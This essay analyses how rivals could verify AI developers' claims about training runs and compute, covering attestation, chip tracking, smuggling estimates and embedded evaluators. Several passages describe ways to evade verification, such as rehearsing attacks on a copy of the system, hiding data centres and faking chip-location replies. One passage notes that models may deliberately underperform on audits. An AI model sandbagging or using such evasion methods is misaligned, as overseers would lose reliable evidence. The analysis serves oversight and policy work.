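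The other remedy is to avoid depending on any single device. Cankaya's system does this by comparing results from computers that different parties trust. Those computers must come from different suppliers and share as little code as possible, because a flaw common to all of them would defeat the comparison. An inspector should also be able to remove one of the shared optical parts without notice for laboratory examination, even if that destroys it.

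Baker and colleagues extend the idea beyond computers. They describe six largely independent layers of verification:

1. security features built into AI chips
2. taps on the network between chips
3. sensors that measure power and other physical effects
4. programmes for whistleblowers
5. interviews with staff
6. the work of national intelligence agencies

They think each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. For now, they expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers, and they are unsure how effective the three that rely on people would be.

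If several layers really are independent, even weak ones add up. With detection chances *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance that at least one of them catches a violation is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…

Three layers of verification that each have a 20% chance of detecting a violation would together have a 49% chance if they were independent. That figure overstates the protection when one weakness affects several layers. A developer with full control of its building might be able to interfere with the chips, the taps and the sensors. It would have much less control over whether an engineer reported a violation.

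### Would a modest chance of detection be enough?

Cankaya's view that a modest chance of detection can deter a cheat who wants to stay hidden comes from an idea in cryptography, the covert adversary, which Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell introduced. If *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost of exposure and *G* the expected gain from cheating, deterrence works when

*p* × *C* > *G*

If a developer would lose ten times as much from exposure as it could gain from a secret training run, any chance of detection above 10% should deter it.

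In ordinary computer security, an attacker can try again after each failure, and the defender has to stop every attempt. But a developer hiding a training run has to avoid detection every time, because one failure exposes it. The risk also grows the longer the run lasts. If a hidden run lasted 20 weeks and had a 5% chance of discovery each week, the total chance of discovery would be about 64%.

This argument seems right for the many small ways in which a developer might shade its evidence, but three difficulties limit it.

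A developer could practice evading the checks in advance. Cankaya acknowledges that a state could build a copy of the verification system, test attacks on it in secret and use only those that worked. The real chance of detection could then be well below what honest testers had measured. The attack would still have to get past every layer at once, each time the developer used it.

Evidence of cheating can also be ambiguous, because a mismatch may come from a fault. If a check detects half of all violations but the rival can tell only one in five of those from an accident, the chance of exposure is 10%. Treating every mismatch as fraud would be no better, since honest developers' systems have faults too. Cankaya proposes learning the usual causes of false alarms through testing and agreeing on steps for investigating the rest. A developer acting alone has no such agreement. It can promise to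 explain any mismatch, but the rival does not have to accept the explanation.

The most serious difficulty is that the gain from cheating, *G*, may exceed the loss from being caught, *C*. No chance of detection, *p*, is then high enough to deter cheating, because *p* cannot exceed 1. Some governments may fear that a rival's secret project will give it overwhelming power, and a developer that expected to gain such power might not care much about being exposed afterwards. *C* may also be small for a developer that has signed no agreement. It would lose whatever trust its evidence had earned and might provoke its rival, but it would face no agreed penalty, and in the early stages it would have little trust to lose. A modest chance of detection is therefore least reassuring about secret projects that could bring overwhelming power, the kind of cheating a rival fears most.

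### Remedies that need no rival

A developer can make its evidence depend less on its own honesty without waiting for anyone's consent. It can rent chips from a host that controls physical access and vouches for the machines. It can have a neutral host run safety tests and other small jobs, and repeat them on hardware from different makers, so that the whole result doesn't depend on one company's key. It can also publish hashes and keep the records behind them, which remain useful if a chipmaker later stops vouching for a chip.

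The developer can carry out other measures only in part. It can put its servers in sealed enclosures and film them, but a rival would then have to trust the seals and the film. It can ask chipmakers for open designs, but only the chipmakers can build those into their products, and the rival would want to check the finished chips. It cannot supply the rival's half of a system that compares computers trusted by opposing sides.

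Whistleblower protection may be the most neglected step a developer could take immediately. It requires no new hardware, and Baker and colleagues consider such programmes relatively simple and ready to implement. A developer could release its staff from any duty of silence about false attestations and give them a safe channel to an outside body. How well this guards against deception depends on how many people would have to know about the deception and how loyal they are to the developer.

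## What does the evidence leave out?

If nobody had tampered with the chips, and every signed report, activity log and rerun were accurate, a rival would know what the developer computed, but perhaps not why. It would also know nothing about any chips the evidence did not cover.

### One computation, several purposes

Arms control negotiators have also had to work out what other technologies are being used for. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, gives the example of a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. The purpose of a missile silo is much easier to identify. The comparison comes from the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe. Their paper *Dual Use Deception* (2023) explains that when states cannot tell a military technology from its civilian counterpart, they need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to check limits on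 it.

Even a very intrusive inspection may not be enough to show that AI training is benign. A sample from a fermenter shows what is growing in it, but a developer would train a model to find software flaws in much the same way whether it wanted to repair them or exploit them. An inspector who could read all the code and data might still not know which the developer intended.

A verifier can infer even less about purpose from the total amount of computing. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per weight for each token, so a model with 70 billion weights trained on 24 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ FLOP, whether the tokens come from novels, computer code or intercepted messages.

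Governments use such totals as a rough guide to what a model can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Summary*, an informal guide to its report by Scher and Thiergart, calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for capability. Baker and colleagues expect better algorithms to keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires, so a developer could stay under the same FLOP limit every year and still produce increasingly dangerous models.

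Baker and colleagues warn that meeting a technical rule does not show that the policy has achieved its aim. A limit on FLOP or on a test score is easy to state precisely, but "preventing harmful capabilities" is not, so someone has to argue separately that the limit serves the aim. They suggest that technical experts, policymakers and the people affected work on such rules together, set cautious limits where they cannot target the harm exactly, and revise those limits as they learn more. A developer acting alone can set a cautious limit, but its rival has had no say in what the limit is meant to prevent.

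Military use shows how hard it is to write such a rule. Baker and colleagues list restricting the use of weapons data in training as one option. They add that a small model may often be enough for a narrow military application, and small models fall outside their scheme. Even for a large model, they aim to verify a rule that covers, say, 90% of the training data, but not necessarily one that covers all of it, because a developer could break the stricter rule with little compute. The remaining 10% could matter a great deal, since it would be a trillion tokens in a data set of 10 trillion.

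A model with no weapons data in its training could also be useful to an army, which needs software, translation and planning like any other large organisation. Once the army installs the model in mobile equipment, outsiders have even less evidence to examine. Harack and colleagues think five years of serious effort could make rules on data centre computations verifiable, but they expect verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited.

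### What happens after the training run?

A signed report on a training run does not cover later changes to the model, which can be cheap. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says the Chinese developer DeepSeek spent less than $300,000 on the later training that turned its general model V3 into R1, a model known for step-by-step reasoning.

The later training is easy to miss because it costs so little. If a chip-hour cost $2, then $300,000 would buy 150,000 chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips provides that many in an hour and a half. This is about 0.2% of the site's capacity over a month, far less than the error in compute accounting, which is 10% even on an optimistic estimate.

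Signed reports can cover each round of fine-tuning too. But the developer could also fine-tune a copy it never releases, and the signed reports on the public version would still be accurate.

Owners can also put their hardware to new uses. The Chinese trading firm High-Flyer spent roughly $180 million on two data centres for its research. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, only four other Chinese companies had as many chips at the time, all of them major technology companies. High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he was looking for a way to describe the entire financial market. He later founded DeepSeek. An accurate report on High-Flyer's chips in the firm's early years would have described financial research and given a rival little warning of DeepSeek.

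MIRI suggests one remedy, which is chips that can run models but not train them. Companies already sell chips specialised for inference, but MIRI warns that a determined state might be able to train on them anyway, so designers would have to deliberately prevent training. If such chips existed, a developer could fill a site with them and give a rival some assurance about the site's future use as well as its past use, though the site could still run models for a military customer.

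### What does an attested safety test add?

A test of the finished model comes closer to what a rival cares about than a record of its training. The difficulty is that the developer does not want to hand over the weights, and the tester does not want to hand over the questions, since the developer could train the model to pass. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use a TEE to get around this:

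1. The TEE starts from a published software image and signs a report that confirms it.
2. The developer checks the report and sends in its encrypted weights. The tester checks it too, and sends in an encrypted test program and questions.
3. The TEE runs the test. It signs a statement that contains the hashes of the model, the program and the questions, together with a single overall result.
4. The statement goes into a public log.
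5. When customers later use the model, another TEE checks that its hash matches the one in the log, and stops if it does not. It signs each answer together with the test result.

The last step deals with a trick that MIRI also mentions, in which the model a developer submits for testing is weaker than the one it uses.

In this design, the tester agrees on the test with a regulator. A developer acting alone could instead invite its rival to supply the questions. The rival would have to take part but would not have to reveal anything about its own AI. The rival might still hesitate, because if the questions leaked, a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon could reveal what the rival knows about building one.

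Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's TEE, which uses CPUs. To fit a Llama model with 8 billion weights in the TEE, they compressed the weights to 4 bits each. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests and compared the results with those of the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU.

| Measure | Compressed model in the TEE | Full model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 58.9% |
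| Toxic replies to provocative prompts | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The TEE therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper emphasises an overhead of 21.7 times, but that figure matches a CPU without the TEE. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times, and the PAL\*M tests on an H100 suggest it could be much lower.

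The lower exam score may be the more serious problem. Schnabl and colleagues attribute it to the compression and to a difference in how much text the model could take in at once. Their method lets a developer prove that the compressed model came from the full one, and they treat the compressed model's test result as a valid approximation of the full model's. A rival worried about a model's most dangerous abilities would have reason to object, because the tested model was weaker than the developer's full model. The confidential GPUs now on sale remove the need to compress a model this small.

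A high score on a test of the full model proves that the model has an ability, but a low score could mean that it lacks the ability, that the questions failed to bring it out, or that the model deliberately underperformed. Schnabl and colleagues list deliberate underperformance among the known problems with audits. Even if the model does lack the ability, fine-tuning might add it the following week. MIRI says that, as of 2026, AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

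None of this evidence shows what the owner intends to do. If a test showed that a model was very good at breaking into computers, the rival would still have to guess whether the owner would use it for that. If the model scored badly, the rival would have less reason to worry about that model, but the owner might still plan to build a more capable one.

The signed answers in step 5 come closest to showing how the model is used. But they go to the customers, and a rival could learn what the model was used for only by reading what customers asked. They also cover only the copies that run inside TEEs, so anyone with another copy of the weights could run it elsewhere and produce no record. MIRI thinks it may be possible to monitor every copy of a model if its owner keeps the weights in a small number of data centres and can prevent their theft.

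### How many chips are missing from the record?

Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can escape outsiders' notice. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have supplied some of the demand. Researchers measure this trade in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the speed of the smuggled chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists allege went missing on the way to legitimate buyers, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Adjusting this down for allegations that may be false and up for undetected smuggling gives a median of about 530,000. The second estimates how many dealers were selling banned chips inside China and how much each sold, which gives about 700,000.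 Combining the two estimates gives a median of 660,000.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) made an estimate for 2024 alone. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk later extended that work to 2025.

| Source | Period | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
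| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Both later estimates borrow from the CNAS model, so the three are not independent. The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI considers it possible that investigators found 80% of the smuggling, which would make the true total 1.25 times what they found, or 10%, which would make it ten times what they found.

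By the median estimate, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's computing power. The Chinese government may know about them, and many presumably do ordinary commercial work. But an American official checking a Chinese declaration against the manufacturers' sales records would not find them there.

Legally sold chips are also hard to count. In April 2026, Epoch AI removed about 1 million H100-equivalents, around 5% of the world total, from one of its public data sets because it had failed to subtract chips that belonged to the cloud company Oracle. That correction was larger than its median estimate of all the smuggling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes a similar difficulty with Nvidia's older A100. Nvidia sold the chip all over the world, so analysts can only roughly estimate how many went to China.

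### How low could a strict regime push the number?

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this course but does not predict it. It also estimates how much computing power China could secretly divert if the United States carried out the recommended policies competently.

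A reader quotes the result in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post from the same group. If China began a well-run effort a year before the deal, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The group is 80% confident in this range, so 0.1% is close to the best case. It also says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

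Even 0.1% is a lot of computing. Epoch AI's figures imply a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which 0.1% is 20,000. At 40% utilisation for 100 days, they could perform

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about a seventh of the computing estimated for Grok 4 and seven times the European Union's threshold for models with high-impact capabilities. At 1.4%, a secret project could train a model using about twice as much computing as Grok 4. The world's stock would probably be much larger by the time of any deal. The group's median for a secret project was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of detection.

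No such regime exists, so the undeclared share today could easily be higher. The estimate also suggests that if a state could hide 1% of the world's chips, a rival would gain little from making its checks on a declared site strict enough to catch a run on a few hundred chips.

### Looking for the rest

**Satellite images** work best for large sites that nobody tries to hide. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the sites on its public map, which relies heavily on such images, held about 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images, including infrared ones, a useful supplement but say they cannot reveal every site. A state could put a data centre underground, under water or inside what looks like another kind of building, or spread the work over many small sites. Baker and colleagues add that each option costs more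 and involves more people, any of whom might reveal the secret.

**Power data** have a similar limit. Harack and colleagues think outside observation can show in broad terms how a state invests in chips and electricity, but not what it computes. If each H100 needed 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a site with 20,000 would draw 30 megawatts. That is about 2% of Colossus 2's power capacity, and a large factory can use as much. Baker and colleagues chose to account for chips instead of electricity partly because electricity has so many other uses.

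**A chip registry** would record who owns each chip and where it is. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, inspectors would check random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Tracing the millions of chips already sold would be harder. MIRI also favours tracking chips over searching for data centres, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips. It suggests that timing a chip's replies to several distant servers could confirm its rough location, although someone who extracted the chip's private key could fake those replies.

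Comparing records can reveal discrepancies, as in a case that Epoch AI includes in its estimate. Journalists reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. This does not prove that the other 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI allows that none may have. Physical checks can also fail. In *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives, the policy analyst Gregory Allen describes smugglers who tricked inspectors into believing that missing machines were still in place.

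**Whistleblowers** could report a project that no sensor covers. Baker and colleagues counted the people whom developers credited on well-known models and found 287 for GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a secret project, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.99²⁸⁷ ≈ 94%

With 20 people, the chance of a report falls to 18%. The organisers would choose people they trusted, so the true chance could be lower. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to take over more of the engineering, so fewer people would need to know. To make reports more likely, they suggest regular in-person meetings between staff and verifiers, financial rewards, and letting staff see some of what their employer has declared, so that an engineer who knows a site is missing from the list could say so.

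### Why can't a company vouch for its country?

A company can do a good deal to show that it has no other large project of its own. It can list the chips it owns and rents, ask its suppliers and cloud companies to confirm the list, and let outside auditors check whether its reported spending on computing makes sense. Baker and colleagues recommend such audits and simple plausibility checks. For example, they would be suspicious of a major AI company that claimed to have used $1 billion worth of computing for weather simulations.

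The company has no such access to its government's records, or to those of its domestic competitors. A secret state project would have its own budget, staff and chips, and the company might not know it existed. In November 2024 the top recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire artificial general intelligence (Berg and Ho, 2025, *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*). If the government built such a programme in its own data centres, flawless evidence from every site OpenAI uses would give China no information about it.

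Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rent from data centres abroad, a practice American rules generally allow. A complete count of the chips in China would therefore miss some of the computing that Chinese developers use, and the host countries would have to account for the rest.

Under an agreement, a government could take responsibility for the companies on its territory. Baker and colleagues suggest that a state should normally discover violations at home before foreign inspectors do, so its failure to report one could be a sign that it was involved. A company acting alone cannot place its government under any such duty or promise that the government will never demand the company's models for military use.

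### Which evidence fits which claim?

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations advisory brief, uses "verification" for claims about things as different as the properties of a training run, the results of safety tests and the uses of a finished system. The table lists what a developer would need to support several such claims, assuming all the evidence is genuine.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What a rival could still doubt |
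|---|---|---|
| "This model came from this data" | A signed training report and a published training program, or reruns of random segments | Whether a small part of the data was harmful, and whether anyone has fine-tuned the model since |
| "This model lacks a dangerous ability" | An attested test of the full model, with secret questions from an outsider | Abilities that the test missed or that fine-tuning could add |
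| "Our customers use the model we tested" | Signed answers that carry the tested model's hash | What happens to other copies of the weights |
| "This site did no training" | Trustworthy activity logs from every chip, or a full record of the site's traffic with reruns | Runs small enough to fit within the error, and work at other sites |
| "We have no other project" | An account of all owned and rented chips, confirmation from suppliers, audited spending and protection for whistleblowers | Chips obtained through intermediaries, and small projects |
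| "Our country has no other project" | Government declarations, a chip registry, inspections and the rival's own intelligence | A hidden stock of perhaps 0.1–1.4% of the world's computing, even under a strict regime |
| "We will use our models only for civilian purposes" | Records of past use, which support the claim only indirectly | Any later change of plan or of government |

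## Which of these measures has anyone adopted voluntarily?

As of 5 December 2026, no AI developer appears to have attested a frontier training run to a rival. This judgement is based on companies' announcements and the limits of current hardware, not an exhaustive search. A developer could have privately shown such evidence to a government, but that would be surprising because Blackwell chips can protect only eight GPUs as a unit, and in May *AViD Workshop 2026* still listed assurance of training as a direction for future research.

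People inside the companies also think the tools are missing. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 people who work at frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The signatories want the option to slow automated AI development, and note that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Companies have adopted or begun testing several related measures.

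| Measure | What it covers | Who sees the evidence | Does it concern training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's design for confidential inference | The software that runs a finished model | The model's owner and its users | No |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | A chip's identity and rough location | The chip's owner and American export officials | No |
| Amodo's pilot | Whether reruns match recorded work | Amodo, so far | Probably not yet |
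| Lucid Computing's testbed | Where chips are, how they are used and which model they have loaded | An outside team of attackers, then the public | Only indirectly |
| Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Risks and safety practices | The assessors, who publish edited reports | Partly, at Anthropic |
| Anthropic's training delay | The start date of its next large run | The public has the chief executive's statement | Yes |
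| OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves | How well each new model predicts text | Everyone | Yes |

### Evidence about a model's answers

Anthropic has taken two steps towards hardware-based evidence, both concerning finished models. The first is a reference design, *Confidential Inference Systems*, which it published in June 2025 with Pattern Labs, an AI security company. The design involves the model's owner, the user and the company that runs the computers, each of whom wants to keep secrets from the others.

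The model runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE). A separate service releases the decryption keys only after checking the TEE's signed report. Users can check the report too.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic expressly exclude training and the connections between GPUs from the scope of their paper. They present design principles and likely attacks, not a service in operation.

They also suggest that the owner of a model with dangerous abilities may want to isolate the weights from the start of pretraining (the long first round of training), so that even the owner has no direct access to them. This is meant to prevent theft, but a developer that did it would also have a better answer for a rival worried that the developer's staff might secretly fine-tune a copy.

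Anthropic's second step is a public commitment, quoted in *AViD Workshop 2026*, to build a prototype of provable inference. The technique would sign a model's outputs so that others could attribute them to a specific set of weights. Developers have probably started with inference because customers will pay for privacy, while nobody pays a developer to prove how it trained a model.

### Evidence about where chips are

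Fleet Intelligence, a tool Nvidia introduced in 2025, already works on a much larger scale. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Customers use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency responsible for export controls. If each chip has the computing power of one H100, together they amount to about 0.5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

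The GPU tracking system relies on server telemetry and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. A chip that answers a trusted server within one millisecond can be no more than about 100 km away, because the signal has to travel there and back in that time.

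Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) collects several limits of this method:

- Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart.
- It cannot show who is using a chip, so a customer in another country could be renting it.
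- Nvidia supports the signed reports that the tool relies on only for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

Adoption of Nvidia's tool is also less voluntary than it looks. Nvidia will require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use it, but has not given a start date. According to a report in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud companies in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring programme to become official partners. Nvidia was acting under political pressure. Voltgrid News notes that the announcement came three days before Nvidia's chief executive was due to testify to a Senate committee, while lawmakers were considering a bill to make location checks compulsory.

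American officials could use this evidence to look for smuggled chips. It would do little to reassure China, whose internet regulator cited American calls for tracking functions when it summoned Nvidia in 2025. It also doesn't help a developer show what its chips compute.

### Two pilots on a few servers

Amodo and Lucid Computing are trying to find out whether verification methods work on real machines. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot recomputation system on one rack of Nvidia H200s. It combines network taps with DiFR, a method for checking a model's outputs against a rerun. Amodo hopes that such tools will eventually support claims like these:

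- A set of chips is doing only inference.
- The model in use is one that has passed certain tests.
- A training run is following agreed code and data.

The pilot seems closest to the first two, since DiFR deals with inference. Amodo says it needs companies and governments to tell it which claims matter most, because some tools work for only one claim.

Lucid has published a more detailed plan. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a system that it is adding to two servers with eight H100s each, at a government-funded research institute that uses its machines for ordinary work. The system has to support three claims:

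| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Where the computing takes place | An identity fixed in the hardware, and an audit of the location |
| How the chips are used | A signed list of jobs, compared with telemetry |
| Which model is loaded | Attestation from the TEEs on the CPUs and GPUs |

Lucid wants to avoid depending on any single root of trust. A separate control board starts before the rest of the server, checks the firmware of the other components and signs the power readings. A programmable network card restricts the traffic and records measurements of it without keeping its contents. Another machine inside the cluster compares all these signals with the list of jobs, then issues a receipt linked to the previous one.

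The most unusual part of the project is that the institute, not Lucid, directs the red team, the specialists who try to break the system. The institute writes the test plan, and Lucid does not review it in advance. The attacks will include forged attestations, false power readings, hidden network routes and physical tampering. Before testing begins, both sides agree on how to publish the results, including failures. This is an advance on earlier tests of verification methods. Rahman and Tajdari, for example, designed the disguises they used to test their own classifier.

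Lucid has also set targets for the system. It must detect when someone moves the GPUs without permission or sends more network traffic than allowed, and its estimates of computation from power readings must be within 10% of H100 benchmarks. Lucid must fix every serious vulnerability that the red team finds.

A 10% error is small on 16 chips. At 40% utilisation, they would perform about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP in a month, so the error would be at most about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. With 100,000 chips, the same percentage would be enough to hide a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The target may also be easier to meet on benchmarks than on workloads an operator picks to mislead the monitor, because energy per operation varies widely.

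Lucid Computing concludes that its testbed "is not a treaty-grade verification stack". It acknowledges that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to a hundred thousand chips, and that the hardest part is installing so many devices and making sure each is sound. The system also cannot detect work on chips outside it, and it limits leaks through side channels without eliminating them.

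Neither company's account includes results. Lucid was just starting its project, which it expects to take 18 months. Lucid cites Amodo's survey of the field, which rates the security of recomputation servers and the secure installation of taps as not on track and reports that red-teaming of recomputation has not started.

### Access for people

Developers have been more willing to give outsiders access than to produce evidence from chips. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, "like compute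 or training information", is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can study this material and publish their conclusions.

Anthropic committed to the idea on its own in September. It also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

This arrangement can cover training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted embedded evaluators to help assess training processes as well as finished models. He called their access "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments", in a passage quoted by Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

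Someone inside the company can ask why a job is running or hear about a project that is missing from the records, neither of which is possible with a signed report from a chip. But the rival has to trust the assessor, and the developer can end the access. Gyges thinks METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

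METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. In November it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based partly on a private version of that report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

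The more serious problem for a rival is that it can see little of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this and list the kinds of important evidence it was unable to discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so the redactions were meant to keep the evidence from its rivals. A competitor can still rely on METR's conclusion if it trusts METR, but otherwise it has little evidence to check.

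In November, OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A competing American company might find these assessors credible, particularly since METR now works with both firms, but the Chinese government has much less reason to trust American organisations that depend on an American company's permission.

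### Did Anthropic's training delay happen?

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, without waiting for its competitors to do the same. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the delay as one of the voluntary steps Anthropic has taken towards rules he proposes for frontier developers. The delay is meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei says that no incident prompted it. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects.

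The public evidence for the delay is Amodei's word. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the paragraph that announces the delay, which contains dates and reasons but no measurements that an outsider could check. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) also attributes the news to Amodei.

In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, a reader, Archimedes, asked how anyone could know that this was a real pause. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and be using its chips for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a false claim made so publicly. That argument is reasonable for the transfer of staff, which more than 100 people experienced, but fewer people may know whether Anthropic had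 really meant to start the run in November.

Evidence from chips could not settle this either. Complete and trustworthy records could show that no enormous training run took place in December, but not whether Anthropic had postponed one or had never scheduled one. Even the absence of such a run would be hard to prove, because Anthropic's research continues during the delay and may include training smaller models.

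METR's staff may be able to see internal plans and ask about them, so they are better placed than a chip to confirm the delay. Their two November reports came out on the 5th, before the announcement, so the reports could not confirm the delay.

It may also matter fairly little whether the delay is real. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a model in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If he is right, Anthropic would gain little by faking the delay and could lose a lot of trust. That makes its claim easier to believe, but also less important.

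Anthropic also promised that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. This promise is even harder to check from outside. The statistician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly short. Lifland expects the promise to have more effect than the training delay, pushing back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress. Provable inference might show which model had produced a piece of work, but an assessor would still have to judge what the work was for.

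Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a form of restraint that would be easier to check. A company would log all its computing, classify each job by whether it helps make AI more capable, and publish the totals once an independent auditor had verified them. In their illustration, a company cuts the share of its computing that goes to making AI more capable from 64% to 19%, and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. An outsider could see the change without learning what any particular experiment was about. Larsen and Dean admit that it is hard to decide which jobs make AI more capable, and they are not very confident in the details.

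### Training figures that competitors can read

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published one measurement of their training, pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after the first round of training. A lower figure is better. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's losses going back to GPT-3.5. He suggested that developers adopt common limits and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

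Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December by publishing the company's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) notes that developers rarely share such data and says he is "responding in kind". No agreement required either company to publish, and Anthropic did so within weeks of the other company.

Readers have to take both companies' word for the figures. Even if the figures are accurate, they cover only pretraining, not reinforcement learning. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit.

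## Does one-sided proof change what a rival believes or does?

OpenAI and Anthropic risked little by publishing their loss curves, and a developer with a secret project could have done the same just as easily. A rival therefore learns little about either company's intentions from the curves. Political scientists have long studied when a state should believe reassurance from an adversary that has reason to deceive it. They wrote mostly about troops and missiles, but much of their reasoning applies to logs and attestations.

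In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, an overview of his work, describes signals as ways of conveying intentions "on the cheap". A promise is one example. An index is evidence of how a state will behave that the state can't easily fake, either because faking it would demand too great a sacrifice or because the evidence is too much a part of what the state is.

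A developer's announcement that its training is benign is a signal in this sense. A log that the developer can forge is no better than the announcement, but a log that nobody can tamper with is closer to an index, because a covert training run would change the readings whether or not the developer wanted it to.

### Which costs persuade?

Later writers tend to call all such evidence signals and ask what it costs to send. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways for leaders to make their intentions believable. They can sink costs, by paying up front for something like mobilising troops, or tie their hands, by committing themselves so publicly that voters would punish them for backing down. In his model, leaders never bluff with either method, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely.

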